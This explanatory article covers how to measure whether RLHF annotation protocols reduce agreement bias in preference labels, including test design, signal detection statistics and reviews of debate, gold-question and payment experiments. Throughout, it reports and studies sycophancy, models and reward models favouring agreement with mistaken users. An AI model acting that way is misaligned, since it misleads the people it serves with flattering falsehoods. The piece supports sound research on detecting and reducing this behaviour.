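# How to measure whether annotation protocols make preference labels more accurate

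## Preference labels, agreement bias and the four points of measurement

A preference label is a rater's record of which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build language models collect large numbers of these labels and train on them, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method is useful because people can often recognize a better answer even when they can't write down a rule for what makes it better. But a rater may pick an answer because it agrees with the user or with the rater's own views, and the label doesn't record the reason.

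An annotation protocol specifies who the raters are, what they see, what instructions and tools they have, and how their pay depends on their choices. Some protocols are designed to make labels follow accuracy more closely. Researchers can check for this improvement at four points between the rater's choice and the finished model.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step pipeline. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, a second model that scores any response. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses score well.

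To produce a preference label, a rater reads a prompt or a whole conversation, compares the candidate responses and marks a preference on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at the AI company Anthropic, with no tie option. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response the rater chose, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. When several people judge the same pair, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds a step in which the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists expert raters, AI feedback and automatic verifiers as alternatives to ordinary annotators, and the mathematics is the same for each.

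A preference label compares two responses. If both are wrong, it records only which one the rater found less bad. The label's accuracy therefore has a clear meaning when one response is correct and the other is incorrect, but a much less clear one when both are wrong.

The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(y), for a response y to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to raters' choices:

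P(y preferred to y') = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y')), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If y scores 1.5 and y' scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers y is sigmoid(1), or about 73%.

A score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, because predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score for a prompt, for example, changes no prediction.

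Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, it minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is logistic regression on differences in reward. If 70 of 100 raters choose response A over response B, the loss is smallest when A scores about 0.85 above B, because sigmoid(0.85) is about 0.70. The loss depends only on which response each rater chose, so this difference is the same whether the 70 raters chose A because it was true or because it was pleasant to read.

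The policy is the language model that answers users. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the usual training objective as

maximise E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(policy ‖ base model)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model as it was before this step. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities for responses differ. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training can move the policy further from the base model to increase reward. The idealised solution multiplies each response's probability under the base model by e^(β·r(y)), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the base model gives A and B equal probability and the reward difference is 0.85, as above, the policy produces A 70%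 of the time at β = 1 and about 93% of the time at β = 3. This is one way behaviour can shift more than the labels did.

Developers can also use the reward model without retraining anything. In best-of-N sampling, they generate N responses to a prompt, score each one and keep the one with the highest score. Other methods don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, so developers have no separate reward model to inspect.

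### Agreement with the user and agreement with oneself

For example, a user might write, "Antibiotics will clear up my cold faster, so how many days should I take them?" The claim is false because colds are viral and antibiotics act on bacteria. One candidate response suggests a five-day course, while the other explains that antibiotics will not help and recommends rest and fluids.

The user's position on the claim is the stance of the prompt. Here the user states it outright, though as Shapira and colleagues point out, a question can also imply a stance through its framing or tone. The two responses form a mixed pair: one endorses the user's stance and the other corrects it. (The first never says "you are right", but it proceeds as if the user were, which has the same effect.)

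Given this pair, a rater who also believes that antibiotics cure colds picks the five-day course because it fits her belief. A rater who knows that they don't may pick the same response because correcting a person who feels ill seems cold or pedantic. Both labels show agreement bias, the tendency of labels to favour a response because it agrees with someone's belief, whatever its accuracy. The first rater's label shows self-agreement, which is bias toward the rater's own belief, and the second's shows user-agreement, which is bias toward the user's stated belief.

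The two biases produce the same label when the rater and user share a belief, so we can tell which bias produced a label only when their beliefs differ.

| User's stance | Rater's belief | Self-agreement favours | User-agreement favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myth | Myth | The wrong response | The wrong response |
| Myth | Fact | The correct response | The wrong response |
| Fact | Myth | The wrong response | The correct response |
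| Fact | Fact | The correct response | The correct response |

Self-agreement harms labels only where the rater is mistaken, and user-agreement only where the user is. In the third row, a mistaken rater rejects a response for agreeing with a user who is right. An audit that checks only for excessive agreement will miss this error.

How often each row occurs depends partly on the protocol. In author-coupled labelling, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, so every prompt that contains a mistaken belief is judged by someone who holds it. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put questions to two anonymous models and vote on the answers, works this way. So did the early Anthropic interface that Lambert describes, in which the rater held the conversation and then chose between replies. If an independent rater judges the antibiotics pair instead, and three in ten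 people in the rater pool believe the myth, self-agreement pulls toward the wrong response in three labels out of ten rather than in all of them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture on these grounds that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and policies. However, Lambert notes that long conversations become hard to collect if the person holding them cannot also choose the reply that continues them.

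Preference labels can be wrong for reasons other than agreement bias, such as raters favouring long answers or getting tired. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from rater strain by content. Sycophancy involves how the claims in the response relate to the claims in the prompt, whereas strain can change a rater's choice whether or not the response endorses anyone's belief.

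### When agreement is the right answer

Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user when accuracy or sound judgment calls for correction. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied the word to a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, which is broader and harder to count. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that requires three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-description; the response shifts toward that cue; and the shift makes the response a worse guide to what is true, for example by leaving a false premise unexamined. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement do not meet the rule on their own.

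The rule also covers responses that contain no false sentences, such as groundless praise or an answer that omits a needed caveat. Tests built on items with known answers will mostly miss these responses, because they measure sycophancy that involves checkable claims.

A measure that counts all agreement as failure penalizes a model for agreeing with users who are right. Suppose 100 users each state a belief, and 80 of them are right. A model that agrees with those 80 and corrects the other 20 makes no mistakes, but its agreement rate is 80%. A model that contradicts all 100 has an agreement rate of zero, so it scores better on this measure. Similarly, if raters usually choose the response that agrees with the user, their labels may show bias, or may show only that most users in the dataset were right.

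Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, address this by judging the user's claim before the response. They count agreement as a failure only where the claim called for correction or qualification, and they treat strong pushback against a valid claim as a separate error. Their scheme has seven classes of claim, including partially valid, contested and unverifiable ones, because many things people tell a chatbot are neither plainly true nor plainly false. The antibiotics myth is an easy case because it is false. For a contested claim, the correct response may be to lay out the disagreement, so a label cannot be scored simply by which side the preferred response takes.

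### Protocols meant to reduce the bias

Six kinds of protocol recur in discussions of the problem:

- Hiding the user's opinion: raters see the question without the sentence that reveals what the user believes.
- Independent raters: someone other than the author of the prompt judges the responses.
- Guidelines that reward honest disagreement: written instructions tell raters to prefer an accurate correction to a pleasant endorsement.
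- Search tools: raters can look up a claim before they choose.
- Payment for accuracy: raters earn more when they choose correctly on items whose answer the developer already knows.
- Debate: two models or people argue for opposite responses, and the rater decides after reading both sides.

These protocols do not all act on the same bias. Hiding the user's opinion can remove user-agreement, but it does not correct a rater who believes antibiotics work for colds. Guidelines mostly help a rater who knows the truth but hesitates to choose it. Search tools and debate act on the rater's own belief by supplying evidence. Payment could act on both biases if the rater knows the answer or can find it. A protocol can therefore reduce one bias and leave the other unchanged, and a single overall score for label quality will not show which one it reduced.

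### Four places to look

The most direct measure is label accuracy, the share of labels that pick the factually correct response on items whose answer is known. Choosing at random gives 50% on pairs with one correct response. A protocol's effect is the difference in accuracy with and without it on the same items. This measure treats raters as sources of evidence about facts, which is only one of the roles that Coyne distinguishes. Raters may instead stand in for the developer's own judgment, or speak with some authority for the public, and in those roles a label can be legitimate without being factually accurate. Agreement among raters can't replace a known answer, because raters who share a misconception will agree on the wrong response.

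Label accuracy mixes the two kinds of bias together, while the agreement shift isolates the effect of the user's stated opinion. To measure the shift, an experimenter keeps the question and both responses fixed, changes only the opinion stated in the prompt, and records how often raters choose each response. In an invented example, if 40% of raters choose the five-day course when the user expresses no view and 55% choose it when the user endorses the myth, the shift is 15 percentage points. A rater who believes the myth and picks the wrong response both times lowers accuracy but adds nothing to the shift. Because the comparison needs no answer key, it also works on contested questions.

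The reward gap is the reward model's average score for agreeing responses minus its average score for correcting ones, on prompts where the user is wrong. A positive gap means that the scores used in training favour agreement over correction. Scores have no common zero across prompts, so the gap has to be calculated within each prompt and then averaged. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, only mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing response with a correcting one, can shift the relative reward of the two groups. A protocol that improves thousands of other labels may therefore leave the gap unchanged.

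The last point of measurement is the policy's behaviour, specifically how often the trained model agrees with users who are mistaken. Tests also need prompts where the user is right, since otherwise a model that contradicts everybody would pass. This measurement is the closest to what users experience, but it is also the most expensive, because it requires a model trained on the labels in question. Its results are also the hardest to trace back to a cause. To attribute a change in behaviour to a protocol, researchers need at least two sets of labels on the same pairs, one collected under the protocol and one without it. They then need to train a reward model and a policy on each set, with everything else held equal.

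## Testing raters on items with known answers

Measuring label accuracy requires an answer key. To build one, researchers take fact-checked claims, write a message in which a user asserts each claim, and attach a mixed pair of responses. They then randomly assign raters to different protocols and compare label accuracy on the same pairs. A poorly designed test can show a gain in accuracy when raters have only become more suspicious or more patient with long answers.

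### Building the items

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, started with claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, and kept 121 of them. Each claim had to have a plausible false version, relate to beliefs that people hold, have a reliable source that could settle it, and resemble a question that experts meet in practice. The researchers dropped claims whose style gave away the answer and claims whose truth depended heavily on the date. Answers that depend on the date can quickly become wrong. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, acknowledge that one of their 20 political statements, about a decline in undocumented migrants, was true some years earlier but no longer matched the recent trend.

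The responses take more work to prepare than the claims. If the corrections in a test run to 200 words and the endorsements to 80, a protocol that makes raters more patient with long text will raise measured accuracy even if it doesn't help them recognise false claims. Researchers need to match the two responses in each pair for length, fluency, tone and amount of detail. They can check the match by asking a separate group which response is better written, regardless of whether it is true. If that group splits about evenly, the pair is probably well matched. The match is never perfect, because only the correction has to contradict the user. Shuffling which response appears on the left also helps, in case raters favour one position on the screen.

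Random assignment keeps systematic differences between raters from being mistaken for effects of the protocol. If raters can choose whether to use a search tool, the careful ones may choose it more often, and their care will look like an effect of the tool. Researchers can switch a search tool on and off for the same rater, but a test of guidelines on honest disagreement needs separate groups, because the guidelines can keep influencing raters who have read them. Any screening also has to be identical across groups, because dropping inattentive raters from only one group would make that group look better whatever protocol it used.

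### Why some users must be right

Raters, like models, can score 100% on a test where every user's claim is false by always rejecting the claim. A rater who does this would score only 50% on a test where half the users are right.

Raters who are told to reward honest disagreement can easily become more contrary without becoming better judges, and a test that uses only false claims can't distinguish the two. Stein and colleagues avoided this problem by taking 20 published findings and rewriting half of them to contradict the evidence. They point out that equal numbers of true and false statements cancel out any general habit of agreeing.

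The true claims should also be about as hard to judge as the false ones. If they are all obvious, every rater will accept them, and they will be of little use for detecting a protocol that makes raters too suspicious.

### Separating knowledge from a lean toward agreement

Even on a balanced set, a single accuracy figure mixes how well raters tell true claims from false ones with how readily they side with the user. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two.

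The theory assumes that each claim leaves the rater with an impression of how credible it is. True claims seem more credible on average, but some false claims seem more credible than some true ones. The rater picks the response that agrees with the user's claim whenever her impression of the claim passes some threshold. The distance between the average impressions of true and false claims, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures her ability to tell true from false. A second measure, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. At c = 0 she errs equally often on true and false claims. A negative c means she sides with the user too readily.

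Let H be the rate at which raters choose the agreeing response when the user is right, and F the rate when the user is wrong. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For instance, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.45) is −0.13.

The table applies these formulas to three invented protocols. Under the baseline, raters choose the agreeing response 90% of the time when the user is right and 45% of the time when the user is wrong, so d′ = 1.28 + 0.13 = 1.41 and c = −½ · (1.28 − 0.13), or about −0.58.

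| Protocol | Agreeing response chosen, user right | Agreeing response chosen, user wrong | Accuracy, half of users right | d′ | c | Accuracy, 80% of users right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 45% | 72.5% | 1.41 | −0.58 | 83% |
| Removes the lean | 80% | 25% | 77.5% | 1.52 | −0.08 | 79% |
| Adds knowledge | 90% | 20% | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 88% |

The protocol that removes the lean makes raters more willing to contradict all users. They catch many more who are mistaken but also reject more who are right, and their ability to tell true from false hardly changes. (The small rise in d′ comes from using round percentages.) This limits the improvement, because with d′ fixed at 1.41, no threshold gets a rater above about 76% accuracy on a balanced set. With the protocol that adds knowledge, raters catch slightly more of the mistaken users and reject no more of the correct ones.

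If raters had been tested only on false claims, the two protocols would have looked almost the same. Accuracy would have risen from 55% to 75% under one and to 80% under the other, and a researcher might reasonably have picked the cheaper one.

The mix of users also matters, as the last column shows. If 80% of users are right, removing the lean lowers overall accuracy from 83% to 79%, because it adds more errors on correct users than it prevents on mistaken ones. With these numbers, the protocol raises overall accuracy only when fewer than two-thirds of users are right. A developer might still want it, since errors on mistaken users train a model to be sycophantic. Deciding that requires weighing the two kinds of error, which a developer can't do without the error rates for both groups.

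A negative c indicates a tendency to agree with the user, and a low d′ indicates ignorance, only if the raters' mistaken beliefs are unrelated to what users say. In practice, raters and users often believe the same popular myths. If a test pairs popular myths with well-known truths, raters who follow their own beliefs will accept both, and c will be negative even if they ignore the user. Researchers still need the agreement shift to isolate the user's influence.

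### How many labels a comparison needs

An improvement of five percentage points would matter to a developer, but it takes a lot of labels to detect. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rise from 72.5% to 77.5%, each protocol needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.725 · 0.275 + 0.775 · 0.225) / 0.05² ≈ 1,170 labels

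The jump from 72.5% to 85% would need only about 165.

These figures assume independent labels, but labels from the same rater are correlated. A rater who believes one health myth, for example, probably believes others. If each rater supplies m labels and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same rater, the required number of labels grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each protocol needs about 2,280 labels from 114 people. With 200 labels per rater, it needs about 12,800 labels from 64 people. Adding raters therefore helps much more than collecting extra labels from the same raters. Adding claims likewise helps much more than collecting extra labels on the same claims, because a thousand labels on a dozen claims mostly measure how people feel about those dozen.

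Reporting results separately for mistaken and correct users can reduce the number of labels a study needs. In the invented example, removing the lean lowers the error rate from 45% to 25% for mistaken users and raises it from 10% to 20% for correct ones, so overall accuracy rises by five points. Detecting the first change takes only about 85 independent labels per protocol on false claims, and detecting the second takes about 200 on true ones. A balanced set of 400 labels per protocol would show both changes, but the overall gain would probably go undetected.

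### A test on misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues ran an early known-answer test of response pairs in 2023. They gathered 266 misconceptions, about half of them from a podcast on diet myths and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked those using web search. In each item, the user asserted a misconception, one response agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained the error. Five crowdworkers, none of whom was the user, judged each pair, which gave 1,330 labels. They were told only to pick the better response and not to look anything up.

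The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably on harder misconceptions. The researchers also tried such pairs on the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time. The crowdworkers' choices are direct evidence that independent raters without tools sometimes reward a persuasive falsehood, but they are weaker evidence about agreement bias.

Every user in the set was wrong, so a crowdworker who habitually sided against the user would have looked knowledgeable. Sharma and colleagues also prompted a model to deceive, sampled 4,096 agreeing responses, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, but they did not select the corrections this way. The imbalance suited their aim of learning how raters would cope with a skilled but sycophantic model. However, the error rate probably overstates how often raters would choose an ordinary agreeing response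 over an equally polished correction.

The decline with difficulty is hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2 gave to a claim being true. That probability was below 5% for 84% of the claims, so most of the eight difficulty levels separate claims that the model was almost certain were false. The hardest level also contains some doubtful entries, such as the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing", which is closer to an opinion than a factual error. The researchers warn that some of their misconceptions may be true. Such items would tend to collect at the hard end, so part of the decline may come from errors in the answer key.

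The experiment also used only one protocol. Sharma and colleagues expected independent raters to be more reliable than the people who hold the misconceptions, which is plausible, but they had no group of author-raters for comparison.

### Debate against a single adviser

Rahman and colleagues compared two protocols, debate and consultancy, using 68 judges selected from 650 candidates. Half the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. In each session, a judge read a claim, marked it true or false, discussed it over three rounds with one or two AI advisers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then gave a final verdict. In debate, two advisers argued opposite sides. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it defended the wrong answer about half the time. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

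| Judges | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Among mainstream judges, debate was 15 points ahead of the single adviser, a statistically significant difference. Among sceptical judges it was about five points ahead, which was not significant (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helps most when judges hold mainstream beliefs. But debate raised both groups' accuracy by the same seven points. Its lead differed because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct initial answer, mainstream judges still had the right answer at the end only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for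 sceptical judges.

Even that difference between the groups is uncertain. The 448 sessions per protocol came from at most 68 people, so they carry less information than 448 independent judgments would. When Rahman and colleagues accounted for repeated judgments by the same person, they could not establish that debate's advantage depended on prior belief (p = 0.13). The seven-point gains are better supported, but they are before-and-after changes, and a group that only spent 11 minutes thinking about each claim might have improved too.

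Judges with mainstream views started at about 64% accuracy and sceptics at about 61%, a small gap given how much their outlooks differed. Someone can accept the scientific consensus on masks and still misjudge a specific claim about cloth masks. A developer who recruited raters for their worldview would gain very little accuracy on claims like these.

Two earlier studies had found promising results for debate among judges with no prior opinion, using questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges were 84% accurate when two humans debated and 74% accurate with a single human adviser. With AI debaters and advisers, there was no significant difference (78% with debate, 80% with a single adviser). The comparison was not fully randomised, because the researchers began collecting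 debates in February but developed the single-adviser condition only in June, and the pool of participants changed over those months. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters and reported 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. Using unfamiliar fiction excludes judges' prior knowledge from the experiment, along with the beliefs that cause self-agreement.

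Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that judges' biases can undermine debate.

The single adviser is also an odd baseline for preference labelling, because a rater who compares an endorsement with a correction already sees both sides of the question. The main comparisons in all three debate experiments compared debate with a lone, often dishonest adviser, which makes debate look better than it might against an ordinary pair. Debate would add rebuttals to the pair, and perhaps a chance to ask questions, so the useful test is to compare a mixed pair with and without rebuttals. At 11 minutes a session, 1,170 judgments would take about 215 hours for each protocol, not counting repeated labels.

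### Gold questions

Paying raters for accuracy is easier to add to an annotation job than debate is. The developer hides items with known answers, called gold questions, among the ordinary ones, so raters have a reason to be careful with every item.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analysed this arrangement for preference labels, treating the rater as a worker whose effort the employer can't see. If the bonus depends on passing a threshold, she has a reason to aim just above it, and a longer test lets her aim closer to the threshold because luck affects the result less. Randomness in who earns the bonus therefore shrinks slowly as the number of gold questions n grows, at a rate of about 1/√(n log n), whereas it would shrink exponentially if her effort stayed fixed. They recommend a few tens of gold questions, up to about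 a hundred, with nearly certain answers and the same format as the other questions.

The next experiment tested two kinds of gold question on 90 annotators. One kind looked like an ordinary preference pair. The other contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. Annotators who answered every gold question correctly were also more accurate on the remaining items. This difference was larger when the gold questions looked ordinary, so disguised questions are better at identifying careful raters. The experiment doesn't show how much a bonus improves labels, because it compared only the two kinds of question.

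Liu, Cai and colleagues chose as gold questions the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident. For most of the datasets they examined, human labels matched the model on over 90% of these pairs. This method would cause particular trouble for agreement bias, because if the human labels favour agreement, the reward model may have learned to favour it too, and could be most confident about pairs where both are wrong. The developer would then be paying raters to flatter users. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the candidates. For known-answer testing, the experts would need to fact-check the candidates and include some in which the user is right. If every gold question featured a user with a confident false belief, raters would soon learn to earn the bonus by choosing the correction.

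### Paying people to be accurate about politics

Political psychologists have also tested whether payment can shift beliefs that people care about. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) showed 462 US adults 16 news headlines, half true and half false, and offered half the participants up to a dollar for judging them correctly. The average score rose from 10.43 to 11.01 out of 16, or from about 65% to 69%. Partisan bias, the tendency to rate headlines true when they suit one's own party, fell by 31%.

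Nearly all of the change came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Participants with the bonus accepted 52% of these, up from 38%. Their acceptance of false headlines that favoured their own party did not change significantly. This is disappointing for preference labels, because raters reward sycophantic responses when they accept false claims that suit their views.

Stein and colleagues suspected that such headlines were too familiar. People may know that a story is false and endorse it anyway to support their side, and money can put a stop to that. So they wrote statements from research findings that few people would know. In their first study, with 350 participants, a correct answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents. These are the shares of statements that participants rated true:

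| Statement | Flat fee | Paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True, suits own side | 68.1% | 65.8% |
| False, suits own side | 52.1% | 41.8% |
| True, suits other side | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| False, suits other side | 26.2% | 25.2% |

The partisan gap shrank by about a third. The formulas above, applied to these group averages, give a d′ of about 0.4 without payment and about 0.6 with it, for both kinds of statement. Without payment, the lean, c, is −0.26 for statements that suit the participant's own side and +0.45 for those that suit the other side, a difference of 0.71. With payment, the difference is still 0.48. Paid participants were somewhat better at telling true from false (Stein and colleagues couldn't rule out that some looked up answers), but they still applied a much lower standard of proof to statements that suited their own side.

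Larger stakes did not help. In a second study, a correct answer raised the bonus by $1.50 and a wrong one lowered it by $1.50, a difference of $3 per decision, but the gap shrank by only 22%. In a third, participants could avoid any risk by rating a statement false, which left their bonus unchanged. If they had been using ideology to decide when unsure, they should have chosen this option more often as the penalties grew. Much of the bias remained, which suggests that they were confident in their mistakes.

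The two research groups report similar numbers but emphasize different conclusions. In these experiments, payment removed between a fifth and a third of the partisan gap and raised average accuracy by only three or four points. Rathje and colleagues stress that a substantial part of partisan judgment comes from motivation, while Stein and colleagues stress that most of it is sincere. A developer who pays for accuracy should expect a modest gain on politically charged claims, and should rely on evidence rather than bigger bonuses for further improvement.

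Two other experiments by Rathje and colleagues bear on how developers word an annotation task. In one, they paid some participants to identify headlines that their own party would like, and then paid them for accuracy as well. Truth discernment, the number of true headlines rated true minus the number of false headlines rated true, was 2.42 in this group and 3.01 in the group paid only for accuracy. The control group, which got no bonus, scored 2.02, which was not significantly different from 2.42. Asking raters which response the user would like best may similarly make their labels less accurate. In the other experiment, some participants got no bonus but read a short text about how much people value accuracy, and the researchers promised them feedback on their answers. This raised acceptance of true headlines from the other party from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for payment. Written guidelines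 might therefore achieve much of what a bonus does, at almost no cost per label.

### From judging claims to choosing responses

In the COVID-19 and political experiments, people judged whether a claim was true. Raters giving preference labels must also choose between responses, and someone who knows that antibiotics don't cure colds may still choose the response with the five-day course. The experiments also had no user whom participants might try to please. Debate and payment made people's own judgments somewhat more accurate, which is evidence about self-agreement, but the experiments didn't test how either protocol affects user-agreement.

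Researchers could connect the two tasks by giving both to the same raters. Suppose raters label 100 pairs in which the user is wrong and choose the agreeing response in 45 of them. In a later session, the same raters judge the bare claims, mixed in with others. If they believe the claim in 30 of those 45 cases, search tools or debate might correct those 30 errors. In the other 15, the raters chose the agreeing response even though they didn't believe the claim, so guidelines or payment are more likely to help. The claims should come second because asking about truth first would itself prompt raters to be accurate. Even then, the split is approximate because a persuasive agreeing response may have changed what the rater believes.

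## Changing the stated opinion and watching the labels

An experimenter can measure how much a user's stated opinion influences raters by changing only that opinion and comparing the labels. Researchers often run this test on language models and reward models. It needs more care with human raters, because they notice patterns and remember their earlier choices.

### One item in three versions

For the antibiotics item, the experimenter writes one question, "Do antibiotics help with a cold, and how should I treat mine?", and prepares three versions of the prompt:

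- Affirmed: the user adds, "I'm fairly sure they help."
- Denied: the user adds, "I'm fairly sure they don't help."
- Left out: the user adds nothing.

The two responses are identical in every version. A response that opens with "You're right" would fit the first version but not the second, so both responses have to discuss antibiotics without referring to the user. This probably makes the test conservative, since real sycophantic responses often praise the user's reasoning. The two stated opinions should also match in length and confidence, because raters may be more lenient with a user who sounds unsure.

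Let p(affirmed), p(denied) and p(none) be the shares of raters who choose the response that endorses the claim. Over the full range of opinion,

agreement shift = p(affirmed) − p(denied)

The version without an opinion lets us split the shift into the effect of an endorsement, p(affirmed) − p(none), and the effect of a denial, p(none) − p(denied). These effects may differ. A developer considering hiding users' opinions needs to know the effect of an endorsement, because hiding them would change the labels for mistaken users by that amount.

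### Shifts and flips

Each rater should judge only one version of an item. A rater who sees two versions may guess the purpose of the experiment, or may repeat her first choice to look consistent. It is still worth showing each rater the affirmed version of some items and the denied version of others, because any general preference she has, such as for long answers, then affects both sides of the comparison equally.

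This comparison doesn't show which individual labels flip. If 25% of raters would switch toward the user's opinion and 10% would switch away from it, the shift is 15 percentage points, but 35% of labels flip. The shift therefore gives only a minimum for the share of flips. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences, reports a case where many individual ratings differed far more than the average did. Ninety annotators rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help finding weaknesses in software. The average ratings differed by 1.1 points on a 100-point scale, but 22% of the annotators gave the two requests ratings more than 30 points apart.

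Experimenters could observe flips directly by inviting raters back to judge the other version. They would need a control group that sees the same version twice, because people sometimes change their minds anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated identical comparisons after three days and chose the same side in only 68.0% of 75 cases. They were more consistent when their initial preference was strong than when it was slight (73.9% against 58.6%). The sample is tiny, and the responses differed in how a model used its memory of a person, which is more a matter of taste than a question about antibiotics is. Even so, a raw flip rate of 30% in an opinion experiment might be entirely due to raters' ordinary inconsistency.

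Developers who combine labels by majority vote might prefer to count the items whose majority label flips, but chance alone can flip many of them. Suppose 40% of raters would choose the endorsing response when the user affirms the claim, and 25% would when the user denies it. Two panels of five raters who both see the affirmed version will reach different majorities on 43% of such items. If one panel sees the denied version instead, the panels will disagree on only 35.5%. The direction of the flips is more informative, because 28.5% of items flip toward the user's opinion and only 7% flip away from it.

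### Comparing protocols

To compare two protocols, the experimenter measures the shift under each on the same items and subtracts one from the other to get a difference of differences. In an invented example, raters without guidelines choose the endorsing response 55% of the time when the user affirms a claim and 40% when she denies it. Raters with guidelines choose it 43% and 38% of the time. The shift falls from 15 points to 5, so the difference of differences is −10 points. The guidelines also make raters choose the endorsing response less often overall. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the claim is true, so the experimenter has to judge it by measuring accuracy on items with known answers.

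This comparison needs far more labels than measuring one shift, because it combines the uncertainty in four percentages. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting the 15-point shift takes about 170 independent labels per version. Showing that guidelines reduced the shift by 10 points takes about 760 labels in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,000 altogether. The total rises further if raters each provide several labels, although showing each rater the versions equally often limits the increase.

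Percentage points can also mislead when the protocols produce very different overall rates. The Bradley-Terry model works in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and on that scale a rise from 50% to 65% is about as large as a rise from 5% to 9%. So a protocol that makes raters choose endorsements rarely could reduce the shift from 15 points to 4 even if the user's opinion still changed the fitted reward difference about as much as before. Researchers should report the shift in both percentage points and log-odds.

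### Crossing the user's stance with the rater's belief

The shift measures the influence of the user's opinion. To compare that influence with the rater's own belief, the experimenter also has to find out what each rater thinks, again preferably in a later session. Here are invented results for a false claim, showing how often raters choose the response that endorses it:

| | Rater accepts the claim | Rater rejects the claim |
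|---|---|---|
| User accepts the claim | 70% | 40% |
| User rejects the claim | 55% | 25% |

The user's stance makes a 15-point difference whatever the rater believes (70 − 55 and 40 − 25), and the rater's belief makes a 30-point difference whatever the user says (70 − 40 and 55 − 25). Real results would probably be less regular. Raters who are unsure about a claim might follow the user more than either group here, so they would need a separate column.

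Hiding the user's opinion can remove at most the 15 points. It removes all 15 only if raters who see no opinion choose the endorsing response as often as raters who see the user reject the claim. If their rate falls halfway between the two rows, hiding the opinion removes 7.5 points. The 30 points remain because hiding it doesn't change what the raters believe. Neither source explains the last 25%, because both the raters and the user reject the claim in that case. Those raters may have been careless, or liked the endorsing response for its style.

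We should trust the 15-point effect of the user's stance more than the 30-point gap between raters who believe the claim and those who don't, because the experimenter assigns stances at random but can't assign beliefs. People who accept a health myth may also differ from other raters in schooling or in how carefully they read. To test whether belief causes the errors, the experimenter could give a random half of the raters a short, sourced fact sheet on each claim before they label. If the sheet lowered believers' error rate by much less than 30 points, either it failed to persuade them or something other than belief was responsible.

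### The author-coupling conjecture

When people judge responses to their own prompts, only two cells of that table can occur. Those who accept the claim choose the response endorsing it 70% of the time, and those who reject the claim do so 25% of the time. The 45-point difference combines both biases, and the usual experiment can't separate them because researchers can't assign people their beliefs.

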